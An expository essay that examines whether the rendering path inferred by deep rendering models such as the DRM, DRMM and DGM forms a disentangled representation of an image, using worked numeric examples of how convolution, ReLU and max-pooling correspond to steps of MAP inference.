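# Whether the latent configuration inferred by a generative image model is an interpretable, disentangled representation

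## The claim and the background it needs

A generative image model is a probability model of how hidden variables, such as the kind of object in view and its position, produce an image. Inferring those variables from an image gives a description of the image by its causes. Patel, Nguyen and Baraniuk (2015) argued in *A Probabilistic Theory of Deep Learning* that convolutional neural networks, the leading image classifiers of the time, perform this inference for one particular generative model, and that the resulting description is disentangled. In a disentangled description, separate parts stand for separate causes, so changing one cause changes one part.

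To make *THE NORB DATASET, V1.0*, Huang and LeCun (2004) photographed 50 toys from many angles under six lighting conditions, then pasted each toy, slightly shifted and rotated, onto a cluttered background. The dataset stores each picture as a 108 by 108 grid of brightness values between 0 and 255, or 11,664 numbers. It also describes each picture with a much shorter list of numbers. For the first picture in one of the training files, this list begins 0, 8, 5, 10, 4, −3, 0. These numbers stand for a four-legged animal, toy number 8, with the camera 55 degrees above the horizontal, an azimuth (the viewing direction around the toy) of 100 degrees, lighting condition 4, a horizontal shift of 3 pixels and no vertical shift.

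Turning the toy by 20 degrees changes most of its pixels but only one entry in the short list. If the task is to name the object, only the category matters. Everything else on the list is a nuisance factor, which changes the image but not the answer. Nuisance factors multiply, so nine elevations, 18 azimuths and six lighting conditions give 972 views of a single toy, even if its position in the image stays fixed. Huang and LeCun could write down the list because they had arranged the camera and the lamps themselves, but a classifier has only the grid of pixels.

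### From the image back to its causes

A generative model first draws a class and values for the nuisance factors. It then produces a noise-free picture from them (the template) and adds random noise to each pixel. The class and nuisance values are latent variables, which are part of the model but have to be inferred from the image because nobody observes them. The prior is the probability of each setting of the latent variables before the image is seen, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. Under Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, which is the probability of the image if that setting were the true one.

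Suppose a model knows only two classes, animal and truck, and two positions, left and right. With invented numbers, inference for one image might look like this:

| Setting | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal, left | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.13 |
| animal, right | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.26 |
| truck, left | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.012 | 0.52 |
| truck, right | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.09 |

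MAP (maximum a posteriori) inference keeps the row with the highest posterior, here "truck, left", and drops the others, which together hold 48 percent of the probability. The more conventional method adds up the rows for each class, which gives 0.61 for truck and 0.39 for animal, without selecting a position. Patel and colleagues used MAP inference and defended it for cases in which one explanation dominates all the others, as happens when the step from latent variables to image involves almost no noise. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, a review of methods for learning useful descriptions of data, had already written that settling on one setting is "very poor inference" when a great many explain an image about equally well.

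The toy example has one level of nuisance choices, but the full model has many, so its winning row is a sequence that runs from the object class down to the finest detail. Patel and colleagues call such a sequence a rendering path.

### Three operations in a convolutional network

A convolutional network repeats a few simple operations across its layers, and one row of pixels is enough to show them. *Convolutions for Images*, part of an online textbook on deep learning, uses the row 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, where 1 is white and 0 is black, to represent a dark bar on a light background.

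Convolution slides a small set of weights, called a filter, along the image. At each position, it multiplies every weight by the pixel underneath and adds up the products. The filter (1, −1) turns the row into 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0, with a 1 where white changes to black and a −1 where black changes to white. The grid of outputs from one filter is a feature map. The weights can be learned rather than designed by hand. In the textbook's demonstration, a filter that started from random values reached 1.04 and −0.93 after ten training steps, using only the input and the desired output.

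The ReLU, or rectified linear unit, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so the row becomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.

Max-pooling keeps the largest number in each small window. The first three entries, 0, 1, 0, become a single 1. According to *Pooling*, from the same textbook, pooling has no weights to learn, and its output stays the same as long as the largest number remains inside the window. If the left edge of the bar moves one pixel to the right, the three entries become 0, 0, 1 and the result is still 1.

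The 2015 argument rests on matching each of these operations to a step in MAP inference. A filter is a template, and its output measures how well the template fits at each location. The ReLU corresponds to choosing whether to draw the template. If drawing it scores u and leaving it out scores 0, the better score is max(u, 0). Max-pooling corresponds to picking the shift that fits best. When many such layers are stacked, the network's pass from pixels to class becomes a search for the most probable configuration of the whole model.

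In the generative model, the templates and the noise level fix the filter weights, but a real network has no such constraint. To complete the correspondence with real networks, Patel and colleagues drop the constraint, a step they call discriminative relaxation. As a result, a trained network's weights need not describe any process that could have generated its images.

### Discarding a factor or keeping it

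In the pooling example, the next layer receives the number 1 but not the position of the edge. Whether that counts as a success depends on what one wants from the representation.

The NYU project that produced the toy photographs aimed to build systems that recognise objects "independently of pose, illumination, and surrounding clutter". A classifier that gives the same output for all 972 views of a toy is ideal for that purpose. Its output is invariant, meaning that it does not change with the nuisance factors. That output would be no use to a robot that has to pick the toy up, because the robot needs to know which way the toy is facing. It needs a representation that encodes the azimuth separately from the category.

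Bengio and colleagues distinguish disentangling from invariance by whether information is preserved. They start from the premise that the factors behind real data "tend to change independently of each other", and that only a few of them change from one moment to the next. In an image, light sources, shapes and surface materials all affect the same pixels, and a shadow across an object can look like an edge where there is none. A disentangled representation separates these factors while preserving information about them.

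Their case for disentangling is mostly practical. They concluded that the safest policy is to separate as many factors as possible and discard as little information as is practical. It is often hard to know in advance which factors will matter, and one set of features may have to serve several tasks that depend on different factors. For example, one user of a video may want to know who is in it, while another wants to know what those people are doing.

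That made them wary of pooling. Pooled features are more abstract, but the designer has little control over what information is lost, and the pooled values alone are not enough to reconstruct the input accurately. They considered using many overlapping pools, each losing different information, but knew of no learning principle that would guarantee both invariant features and preserved information. They saw it as an open question how to turn "disentangle the factors" into something a training procedure can optimise.

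In a convolutional network's pooling layers, the maximum and the choice of position that achieved it carry different information. In the example, the maximum is 1 and is invariant to small shifts, while the choice, "second position", records the shift. A rendering path consists of such choices, which is why someone could hope to find disentangling in a network full of pooling layers.

### What the 2015 paper claimed

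Patel, Nguyen and Baraniuk, then at Rice University, made the claim while addressing a gap in their derivation. Practical classifiers end with a softmax layer, which converts the last activations into probabilities for the labels in the training data, but the derivation had not produced that layer. The top-level class in the model therefore need not be the same as a dataset label such as "cat" or "car", so they had to explain what it was.

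They answered that the most probable global configuration inferred by the network "can be interpreted as a good representation" of the image, one that "disentangles the many nuisance factors into (nearly) independent components". The components are the top-level class and the inferred nuisance values. On this reading, the softmax layer is just a simple classifier applied to the disentangled description.

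Patel and colleagues word the claim carefully, offering it as an interpretation of their derivation. They prove no theorem about independence at this point, and they do not say how close "nearly" is. A footnote presents the model as a deep, nonlinear generalisation of independent component analysis, a family of methods that look for statistically independent sources behind mixed signals. That would be a substantial gain if it held, since Bengio and colleagues had doubted that a linear transformation could adequately relate independent factors to complex real-world data. Later in the paper, Patel and colleagues derive decision trees (classifiers that sort an image by a series of questions) from a closely related model, and there they write more boldly that the factors in the inferred configuration "vary independently in the world".

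The paper is also imprecise about where the representation is. It places the representation in the activations of the network's second-to-last layer, but by its formula, each of those activations is the log-probability of a candidate class together with its best nuisance values. That score does not specify the nuisance values that produced it. The paper acknowledges elsewhere that these variables are "hidden within the max-pooling units". The claim therefore fits the full configuration, including all the values selected by maximization, much better than it fits the numbers a classifier ordinarily passes on.

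The paper's larger aim was to explain why deep networks work. Existing accounts pointed to invariant features, computing power or the amount of training data, and the authors found no coherent theory among them. They explicitly predicted that, if they were right, a network trained only to name objects would also learn about pose, location and lighting, with no labels for any of these. When the network misclassified a photograph, one could then look through its choices for the one that went wrong.

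The theory also suggested explanations for things people had already noticed. Researchers had learned little about how a network represents an object by inspecting its filters one layer at a time. This may be because, in the model, only the product of the filters across all layers forms a picture of an object. A follow-up paper, *A Probabilistic Framework for Deep Learning* (Patel, Nguyen and Baraniuk, 2016), added a possible reason why convolutional networks do badly on transparent objects. The model assumes that each patch of an image has few sources, but a pixel seen through glass has several. These explanations are plausible, but they were fitted to known facts, so they give the theory only modest support.

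*Deep Convolutional Inverse Graphics Network* (2015), which appeared a month before the Rice paper, presented a model built and trained to learn "interpretable" codes, with latent variables for such things as pose, light, texture and shape. Patel and colleagues made the more surprising claim that ordinary classifiers already compute a disentangled description of an image as a by-product of naming objects.

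### Four questions inside the claim

The model draws class and nuisance values independently of each other, but Patel and colleagues call this "merely a convenient approximation" and give the counterexample that people have difficulty recognising upside-down faces. Independence in a model's prior also doesn't guarantee independence in the world or among the values inferred for a given image.

The toy dataset has an entry for azimuth because Huang and LeCun decided to record it, but MAP inference doesn't require a latent variable to represent azimuth or any other factor that has a name. Training determines what each variable represents, and even perfectly independent variables could represent factors no person would recognise.

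A latent configuration may be too long for a person to use as an explanation, even if each entry is clear by itself. The toy list has eleven entries. In the 2016 model of Patel and colleagues, the path contains a choice among four small shifts and an on/off switch for every location at every level. A single level of 27 by 27 locations would have 729 such pairs.

Another question is whether the path carries any information that the network's features lack. In the theory, feature maps are intermediate results of the inference that yields the path, so the two must overlap. If a weighted sum of activations can already predict the toy's azimuth, the path may be little more than a new name for features that researchers were already studying. It is worth treating as a separate representation only if the winning choices, which pooling discards, add information that the activations lack.

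## How a rendering model builds an image along a path

The simplest rendering model has one layer. It draws a class c, a nuisance value g and a switch a at random, where a is 1 for "on" and 0 for "off". It then looks up the template μ(c, g) for that class and nuisance value, multiplies it by the switch and adds noise:

I = a · μ(c, g) + noise

The noise in each pixel follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. If the switch is off, the image contains only noise.

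A row of four pixels is enough to see the model at work. Let class A have the template (0.6, 0.8) and class B the template (0.8, 0.6), and let the nuisance value be the place where the pair of pixels sits in the row. Two classes in three positions give six templates:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) |
| Class B | (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) | (0, 0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0, 0, 0.8, 0.6) |

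Suppose the model samples class A, position 2 and "on". The noise-free image is (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0), and noise with σ = 0.1 might turn it into (0.05, 0.57, 0.88, −0.03). The twelve settings of class, position and switch produce only seven noise-free images, because all six settings with the switch off give (0, 0, 0, 0). The model still samples a class and a position when the switch is off, but they don't affect the image.

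Patel and colleagues apply this model to small overlapping patches of an image. In their 2015 paper, any rendering function could supply the template, even "a photorealistic computer graphics engine". They added the switch because two neighbouring patches might otherwise both draw the same pixel. A realistic model would turn a patch off whenever its neighbour is on, but the switches would then depend on each other, which complicates inference. They therefore made the switches independent and described this as an approximation. In the 2016 version, "on" has a low prior probability, which is the basis for the assumption of few sources per patch.

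### From one layer to many

A model can store a separate template for every combination of class and nuisance in a four-pixel image, but photographs have far too many combinations. The Deep Rendering Model (DRM) of 2015 and the Deep Rendering Mixture Model (DRMM) of 2016 therefore split the nuisance into levels, from coarse to fine.

Patel and colleagues illustrate this with a face. The top level specifies whose face it is and its overall location and pose. The next level adds details such as a left eye, including its location and whether it is open or closed, but not the length of its eyelashes. Lower levels add finer detail until every pixel has a value. The researchers also compare the process to going backward through a series of four Henri Matisse sculptures, which show a woman's back in progressively more abstract form.

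In the mathematics, each step down is a multiplication by a matrix. The four-pixel example already contains one such step. Moving (0.6, 0.8) to position 2 is the same as multiplying it by a matrix with the rows (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the other two positions have matrices of their own. The deep model chains several steps of this kind, and the nuisance value at each level selects the matrix. With three levels, the model is:

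μ(c, g) = Λ₁(g₁) Λ₂(g₂) Λ₃(g₃) μ(c)

I = μ(c, g) + noise

The model applies the first formula from right to left, starting with μ(c), a small, coarse class template. Λ₃(g₃) turns this into a somewhat finer intermediate image, Λ₂(g₂) refines it further, and Λ₁(g₁) produces the full-size picture. The model draws the class and each level's nuisance value independently, and the nuisance values now include the switches. Each level can also add a constant, which the papers mostly leave out of their formulas.

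In this notation, the rendering path is the sequence (c, g₃, g₂, g₁). The first part of a path, such as (c, g₃), determines an intermediate image. Patel and colleagues treat such a partial path as a class and the remaining choices as its nuisances, so what counts as a class or a nuisance changes from level to level. They suggest that the classes at one level might be types of eye, with gaze direction as the nuisance, while the classes at a lower level might be edge orientations, with edge location as the nuisance.

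These are only illustrations, since the equations don't tie g₂ to gaze direction. At each location, the nuisance values in the 2016 model are only the on/off switch and the small shift to the upper left, upper right, lower left or lower right. The model would have to represent a turned head or a change of lighting through some combination of these choices.

A path contains a great many switches and shifts. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Learning with the Deep Rendering Mixture Model*, list the layers of a network for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits measuring 28 by 28 pixels. After the first pooling step, the network has 32 feature maps of 16 by 16, or 8,192 locations, and each location has its own switch and shift in the corresponding generative model. A complete path therefore contains many more values than the 784 pixels of the image it produces,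 although most of the switches may be off.

### The sum over routes to a pixel

Multiplying out the matrices gives another view of the same model. Each pixel's intensity is a sum over all the routes that lead to it from the class template, passing through one location at each level. With three levels, and leaving out the noise, the intensity at pixel x is:

I(x) = sum over routes p of λ₃(p) a₃(p) · λ₂(p) a₂(p) · λ₁(p) a₁(p)

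Here each λ is a weight on the route and each a is a switch. If any switch is off, the whole product is zero, so a route contributes only if all its switches are on. Patel and colleagues call such a route active. The number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of levels, but only a small fraction are active because switches are rarely on.

Suppose a coarse image has two values, 0.6 and 0.8, and a pixel receives the first with weight 0.5 and the second with weight 1. If both switches are on, the pixel's intensity is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.1. If only the first is on, it is 0.3, and if only the second is on, it is 0.8.

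The papers use "rendering path" both for a single route of this kind and for the complete list of choices. Here it always means the complete list. The 2015 paper also uses "rendering tree" for the complete configuration, which describes it better because a single class at the top branches out to thousands of locations.

The sum also shows that if a switch high up is off and no other active route reaches the locations below it, the switches and shifts at those locations have no effect on the image. The path still contains a value for each of them, just as the four-pixel model assigned a position to a template it never drew. Two paths can therefore differ in many entries and produce exactly the same image.

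### What the levels save

The deep model needs far fewer numbers than a one-layer model with the same choices. For example, an image might have 100 pixels, ten possible classes and three levels of nuisance, each with eight settings (two switch positions times four shifts). The one-layer model would store a 100-pixel template for every combination, or 100 × 10 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 512,000 numbers.

Let the deep model's intermediate images have 50, 20 and 10 entries. It stores eight matrices per level, which comes to 8 × (100 × 50 + 50 × 20 + 20 × 10) = 49,600 numbers, plus 100 for the ten class templates. Now add a fourth level, again with eight settings and an image of 10 entries:

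| | Three levels | Four levels |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer model | 512,000 | 4,096,000 |
| Deep model | 49,700 | 50,500 |

The extra level multiplies the first count by eight but adds only 800 to the second. Patel and colleagues call this an "exponential reduction" in parameters. Their 2015 paper uses a different formula for the deep model, which would give 6,400 for the three-level case. Only the 2016 formula counts every entry of every matrix.

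Even the 2016 count is feasible only because the example has one location per level. With ten locations, each with its own switch and shift, a level would have 8¹⁰ settings, or more than a billion, which is too many to store a matrix for each. The actual models avoid this by building all the matrices at a level from the same small set of learned templates. The matrices differ only in which templates are drawn and where.

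The saving also relies on the assumption that a given setting of g₁ can use the same matrix for every class, whereas a one-layer model can store an unrelated picture for each combination of class and nuisance. If changing g₁ moves a stroke to the left in one digit, it must apply the same operation to the intermediate image of any other digit. This assumption is reasonable for small shifts, but much less obviously so for a change such as turning an object around, which can reveal a side that the coarse image did not contain.

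### Drawing one layer of the DGM

The Deconvolutional Generative Model (DGM) is a later member of the family. In *A Bayesian Perspective of Convolutional Neural Networks through a Deconvolutional Generative Model*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2019) began by looking for a generative process in which inference yields a convolutional network. In its most general form, their model allows any linear transformation at each level, and its latent variables could represent any kind of variation. But they judged that a model this flexible could not learn the properties of natural images in reasonable time.

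They therefore kept only the latent variables they needed to reverse the operations of a convolutional network: a switch for the ReLU and a translation variable for max-pooling. Because the entries on a DGM path were chosen to match these operations, and not by studying how objects vary, there is reason to be cautious about reading them as the causes of an image.

One layer turns a coarse image h₁ into a finer image h₀:

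h₀ = sum over locations p of s(p) · T(p) · B(p) · Γ(p) · h₁(p)

At each location, the model takes a small template Γ(p), perhaps 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 pixels, and scales it by the value of the coarse image there. B(p) pads the result with zeros to the size of the finer image, and T(p) shifts it by the small amount the translation variable specifies. The switch s(p) determines whether the model includes it when adding up the results from all locations.

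In a one-dimensional example, the coarse image is (0.6, 0.8), the template is (1, 0.5) and the finer image is four pixels long. The patch from the first location starts at pixel 1. The patch from the second starts at pixel 2, or at pixel 3 if the translation variable shifts it one pixel to the right.

| Choices | From location 1 | From location 2 | Finer image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on, no shift | (0.6, 0.3, 0, 0) | (0, 0.8, 0.4, 0) | (0.6, 1.1, 0.4, 0) |
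| Both on, second shifted | (0.6, 0.3, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.8, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.8, 0.4) |
| Only the first on | (0.6, 0.3, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0.3, 0, 0) |

The 1.1 in the first row is the same sum of two routes as before. Two patches draw on the same pixel there, which is the kind of collision that led Patel and colleagues to introduce switches. The layer adds the two patches together, whereas an opaque object in a real scene would hide what is behind it.

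Giving each location its own template would still require too many templates. A coarse image with 128 feature maps of 6 by 6 would need 4,608 at that level alone. Nguyen and colleagues make all the locations in a feature map share one template, which reduces the number to 128. This sharing produces convolutions when the model runs in the other direction.

### A prior over whole paths

The DRMM builds its layers in the same way. The DGM differs mainly in how it chooses the path. The DRM and DRMM draw the nuisance values at different levels independently, which Nguyen and colleagues call "rather unrealistic". They point out that in a picture of a person, the position of the head limits where the eyes can be, and if the face is missing, the eyes probably are too. To capture this dependence between parts, the DGM assigns a probability to the whole path at once, given the class.

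The probability depends on a score, η. For every location where the switch is on, the model multiplies the value of the intermediate image by a learned number b, which can vary with the shift. It adds these products over all locations and levels to get η, and then applies a softmax over all the paths available to the class:

P(path | class) = exp(η/σ²) / (sum of exp(η/σ²) over all paths for that class)

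The dependence arises because the choices above each level determine the intermediate image at that level. Suppose the finest level could draw an eye at a location where the intermediate image has the value 0.8 if a head is there and 0 if not. With b = 2 and σ = 1, turning the eye's switch on adds 1.6 to the score if there is a head, so "on" is about five times as likely as "off" (e^1.6 ≈ 5). Without a head, it adds nothing, so the two are equally likely.

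If an eye switch is on where there is no head, the model scales the eye template by 0 and draws nothing. This is also true of the DRMM, even though its switches are independent. Its fine templates also depend on what was drawn at the coarse levels, so removing the head removes the eyes from the image, and shifting the head shifts them too. The rendering step therefore already handles much of the head-and-eyes example. The new prior also makes some combinations of coarse and fine choices more probable than others.

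Nguyen and colleagues chose this prior for mathematical convenience as well as realism. They concede that the formula "might look mysterious at first" and explain that it is a conjugate prior, one whose form fits the likelihood so well that inference stays simple. They wanted the calculation to have the piecewise linear form of a convolutional network. With this prior, the numbers b become the bias terms that a network adds after each convolution, which the DRM derivation had not produced. This improves the match between the model and the network, but it doesn't show that the parts of objects depend on one another in this particular way.

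The prior is also hard to use exactly because its denominator sums over an enormous number of paths. To generate an image from scratch, the DGM procedure calls for Markov chain Monte Carlo, which approaches a fair random draw through many small random changes. In training, Nguyen and colleagues replace the full sum with a sum over only the highest-scoring path for each class. They use the result as a penalty on improbable paths, called Rendering Path Normalization.

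The penalty had small effects on classification. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it reduced the error from 5.57 to 5.35 percent with all 50,000 training labels, and by a few tenths of a point with fewer labels. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it helped when labels were scarce, but with all the labels the error was slightly higher with the penalty (3.57 percent, from a single run) than without it (3.46 percent). These results give the prior some support as a training aid, but they are at best indirect evidence about whether it describes real objects.

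Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020) give a simpler account of the generation process in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, which builds the DGM into a network that passes information both up and down. They draw the label first, with every label equally likely. At each level they then draw every latent on/off variable at random, with a probability that depends on the intermediate image and a bias, and use the outcome to generate the next level. This is much easier to sample from, but in general it doesn't give quite the same distribution as the joint prior. Under the joint prior, a coarse choice is more probable if it allows high-scoring choices further down, and a procedure that draws one level at a time from the top can't take that into account.

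### Redrawing handwritten digits

Nguyen and colleagues show the intermediate images in a five-layer DGM trained on MNIST with 50,000 labelled digits. For each digit, they infer the best switches and shifts from the image, then run the model downwards with those choices to redraw it. The coarsest image is the class template, so it is the same for every example of a given digit. The next image down is still coarse, but the gist of the digit becomes visible at layer 2 and is clearer at layer 1.

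The model therefore builds its pictures from coarse to fine, as intended, and the class and path together preserve enough information to redraw a recognisable digit. These results are weaker than they may seem, because the design already requires the upper images to have lower resolution and the training objective rewards accurate reconstruction. A path with thousands of entries is also large enough to record a 784-pixel digit without separating slant from thickness or any other factor a person would name.

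Reconstructions also bypass the prior, since the switches and shifts come from a real image. Images generated from a class alone would show whether the model has learned which paths are plausible. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the DGM may not generate good-looking images, because it isn't trained to and its main purpose is to improve classification. They suggest adding an adversarial loss, which trains the model against a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones, but they leave this to future work.

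## How inference chooses one path

Before a rendering model can redraw a digit, it must find the switches and shifts that best explain the image. It can't try every path, since a single level with ten locations already has more than a billion settings. The central result of Patel and colleagues is that, under certain assumptions, one pass through a convolutional network finds the most probable path without listing the others. The one-layer model shows where each operation in the network comes from, and its twelve settings can be checked by hand.

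### From Gaussian noise to ReLU and max-pooling

In the one-layer model, the image I is the picture a · μ(c, g) plus Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each pixel. Apart from a constant, the log-probability of the image under a given setting is:

−‖I − a · μ(c, g)‖² / 2σ²

Here ‖v‖² is the sum of the squared entries of v, so a setting scores well if its picture is close to the image. Multiplying out the square, and using a² = a for a switch that is 0 or 1, gives:

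(a · ⟨μ(c, g), I⟩ − a · ‖μ(c, g)‖²/2 − ‖I‖²/2) / σ²

The term ⟨μ(c, g), I⟩ measures the match between the template and the image. It is the same sum of products that a convolutional filter computes at one position. The last term is the same for every setting, so it doesn't affect which setting inference chooses.

MAP inference also takes the prior into account. If all classes and positions are equally probable, only the switch's prior matters. Measured relative to "off", the score of a setting is a · u, where:

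u = (⟨μ(c, g), I⟩ − ‖μ(c, g)‖²/2) / σ² + ln(P(on) / P(off))

Choosing the better state of the switch gives max(u, 0), which is the ReLU. Patel and colleagues treat "off" as missing data in their proof, so the ReLU compares the hypothesis that this part of the image is relevant to the given class and position with the hypothesis that it isn't.

The remaining variables are the position and the class. Matching a template to the image after moving the template one pixel to the right gives the same number as moving the image one pixel to the left instead. Sliding one template along the image therefore gives the matches for all positions, which is a convolution, and taking the largest is max-pooling. This step assumes that an object is equally likely to appear anywhere. If cars are more likely on the ground and planes in the air, as in the 2015 paper's example, the model needs different templates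 in different places, and inference produces a layer without shared weights.

The example here is the four-pixel image (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0), the noise-free picture of class A at position 2. The squared entries of each template add up to 1, so inference subtracts 0.5 from every match. With equal odds on the switch, the logarithm in u is zero. The table leaves out the division by σ², which doesn't change the order of the scores.

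| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, match | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.48 | |
| Class A, after subtraction and ReLU | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Class B, match | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.64 | |
| Class B, after subtraction and ReLU | 0 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.46 |

The switch turns on wherever the match exceeds 0.5. Class A has the larger maximum, so inference correctly chooses the path "class A, position 2, on".

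A prior that favours "off" raises the threshold. If the switch is on only a tenth of the time, the logarithm is ln(1/9), or about −2.2, and with a noise variance of 0.05 the match has to exceed 0.61. The published formulas are unreliable on this point. The main text of the 2016 paper adds the logarithm after the ReLU, where it would change every score equally, but the appendix puts it inside the ReLU, where it sets the threshold. The 2015 paper drops the minus sign in front of ‖μ‖²/2 from one equation to the next. These errors matter little for the comparison with real networks, because those networks learn their biases freely after the discriminative relaxation.

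Ties are a bigger complication. For the blank image (0, 0, 0, 0), all six "off" settings score 0, so there is no single best class or position. The 2016 paper notes that several settings can share the maximum but covers only the case of a unique winner. In the deep model, though, ties are routine, because the shift at a switched-off location has no effect on the image. If all four shifts are equally probable before the image is seen, they remain so afterwards, and the algorithm records the one with the highest match in the path only by convention.

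### Passing the maximum through the levels

With three levels, the match between the image and the picture drawn by a path is:

⟨μ(c, g), I⟩ = μ(c)ᵀ Λ₃(g₃)ᵀ Λ₂(g₂)ᵀ Λ₁(g₁)ᵀ I

The raised T means the matrix transpose. In rendering, Λ₁ spreads each coarse value over a patch of pixels. Its transpose works in the opposite direction, matching the patch against the template to produce one number.

To avoid trying all combinations of g₁, g₂ and g₃, Patel and colleagues use the rule that max(ab, ac) = a · max(b, c) when a is positive. Let a be the value of the intermediate image at some location, and let b and c be the matches for two possible shifts. The better shift is then the same whatever a is. Inference can settle g₁ before it knows anything about the coarser levels, pass up only the best matches, settle g₂ from those, and continue to the top:

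best match for class c = μ(c)ᵀ max over g₃ of Λ₃(g₃)ᵀ [max over g₂ of Λ₂(g₂)ᵀ [max over g₁ of Λ₁(g₁)ᵀ I]]

Each pair of brackets encloses the output of one convolutional layer with its ReLU and max-pooling. Inference chooses the setting at each location separately, so ten locations with eight settings each require 80 comparisons instead of 8¹⁰.

As an example, let the coarse image in the previous section's one-dimensional DGM layer be (0.6, 0.8) for class A and (0.8, 0.6) for class B, with the template (1, 0.5). The picture (0.6, 0.3, 0.8, 0.4) came from class A with both switches on and the second patch shifted.

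| | Calculation | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Location 1 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Location 2, no shift | 0.3 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Location 2, shifted | 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 | 1.00 |

Location 2 keeps the shifted match, so the layer passes up (0.75, 1.00). Matching this pair with the two coarse images gives 1.25 for class A and 1.20 for class B, so inference selects class A. The pair is also 1.25 times the coarse image of class A, so in this case the upward pass has undone the rendering step, except for the scale.

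Inference can choose the wrong path because the deep derivation drops the term ‖μ‖²/2. Patel and colleagues justify this by assuming that ‖μ(c, g)‖² is the same for every path. That is hard to reconcile with switches, since a path with fewer patches switched on usually produces a fainter image. Suppose the image is (0.6, 0.3, 0, 0), which is class A with only the first switch on. Location 2 overlaps the second pixel and gets a match of 0.3 there, which is above zero, so its switch turns on too. The layer passes up (0.75, 0.30), which gives 0.69 for class A and 0.78 for class B. Inference therefore chooses class B with both switches on, even though class A with one switch on reproduces the image exactly. Inference would choose the correct path if the missing term were restored. Huang and colleagues instead normalise the generated features to a constant length, which changes the generative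 model so that it fits the derivation.

### Why the intermediate images can't be negative

If a is negative, the rule for moving the maximum fails, because multiplying by a negative number turns the largest value into the smallest. An example is the two-pixel image (0.6, −0.8), with brightness measured from mid-grey so that dark pixels are negative. The model has one coarse location and can draw a single-pixel template of value 1 at either pixel. The coarse value is 1 for class A and −1 for class B, so class B draws a dark spot where class A would draw a bright one.

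The matches for the two places are 0.6 and −0.8. The upward pass keeps 0.6, the larger, before it has considered the class.

| | Score from the upward pass | True best score | True best place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 | First |
| Class B | −1 × 0.6 = −0.6 | −1 × −0.8 = 0.8 | Second |

The upward pass picks class A in the first place, but the most probable explanation is class B in the second.

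Nguyen and colleagues prove the general result for the DGM, that the network's forward pass gives each class a lower bound on the score of its best path. The bound is exact if no intermediate image has a negative value. In the table, −0.6 is a lower bound on 0.8. But these bounds don't reliably rank the classes, since one may be tight and another very loose.

The condition also applies to the class templates, which in the DGM correspond to the weights of the network's final layer. Ordinary training lets those weights take either sign. The forward pass of a standard trained classifier, interpreted as a DGM, will therefore generally give only the lower bound, and the path it selects may not be the most probable.

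The 2015 paper mentions the restriction to positive a in a footnote. In 2016, Patel and colleagues made it part of a version of the model called the Nonnegative DRMM. They enforced it during training by applying a ReLU to the intermediate images as the model redraws its input. The small templates can still contain negative numbers, as long as the intermediate images they add up to don't.

Exact inference is possible without the condition, but it takes much more computation. Inference has to take the maximum at each location where the intermediate image is positive and the minimum where it is negative. Those signs depend on the class and the coarser choices, which the upward pass hasn't reached yet. The 2016 appendix gives an algorithm that computes an answer for every possible pattern of signs and selects among the answers later. Ten locations have 1,024 possible patterns, and the first pooled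 layer of the MNIST network described earlier has 8,192 locations.

### Up for the class, down for the nuisance values

The upward pass ends with a score for each class, which is all that a classifier needs. In general, finding the rest of the path takes a downward pass, which starts from the winning class and traces which choice produced the maximum at each level. Patel and colleagues show that if the intermediate images are non-negative, these choices can be found without information from higher levels, so the network can record the winning switches and shifts during the upward pass. Nguyen and colleagues obtained the paths for their redrawn digits this way, using ReLUs to record whether a feature is present and max-pooling to record where it is.

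If inference can settle the switches and shifts before the class is determined, the best nuisance values must be the same for every class. In the one-dimensional example, the shifted patch scores 1.00 at location 2, against 0.70 for the alternative, whether the picture shows class A or class B. If a blurred patch fits slightly better in the wrong place, evidence from the rest of the image can't move it back. The DGM's prior over whole paths doesn't help, because it multiplies its bias by the same non-negative intermediate value and so only adjusts the threshold.

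That is hard to reconcile with what Patel and colleagues expected in the 2015 paper. They suggested that convolutional networks struggle with occlusion and clutter because they ignore information from the higher levels, and that a downward pass would have a "dramatic impact" on such tasks. In the non-negative model, the downward pass can redraw the image but can't change the path. Context could make a difference through the ‖μ‖² term, which would have turned off the redundant patch in (0.6, 0.3, 0, 0), but the derivation drops that term by assumption.

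### What counts as the representation

The two passes also clarify the ambiguity in the original claim. It describes the representation as the full configuration but locates it in the activations of the second-to-last layer. For the four-pixel image, the full configuration is (A, 2, on), and the activations are 0.50 and 0.46. Moving the object one pixel to the right changes the configuration to (A, 3, on) but does not change either activation.

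However, the activations also carry information that the path lacks. If the original image becomes 50% brighter, the activations rise to 1.00 and 0.94, but the path stays the same. The papers normalise each image first, which avoids this case. In a larger image, though, some patches will match their templates better than others, and a list of switches and shifts doesn't record how strong each match is.

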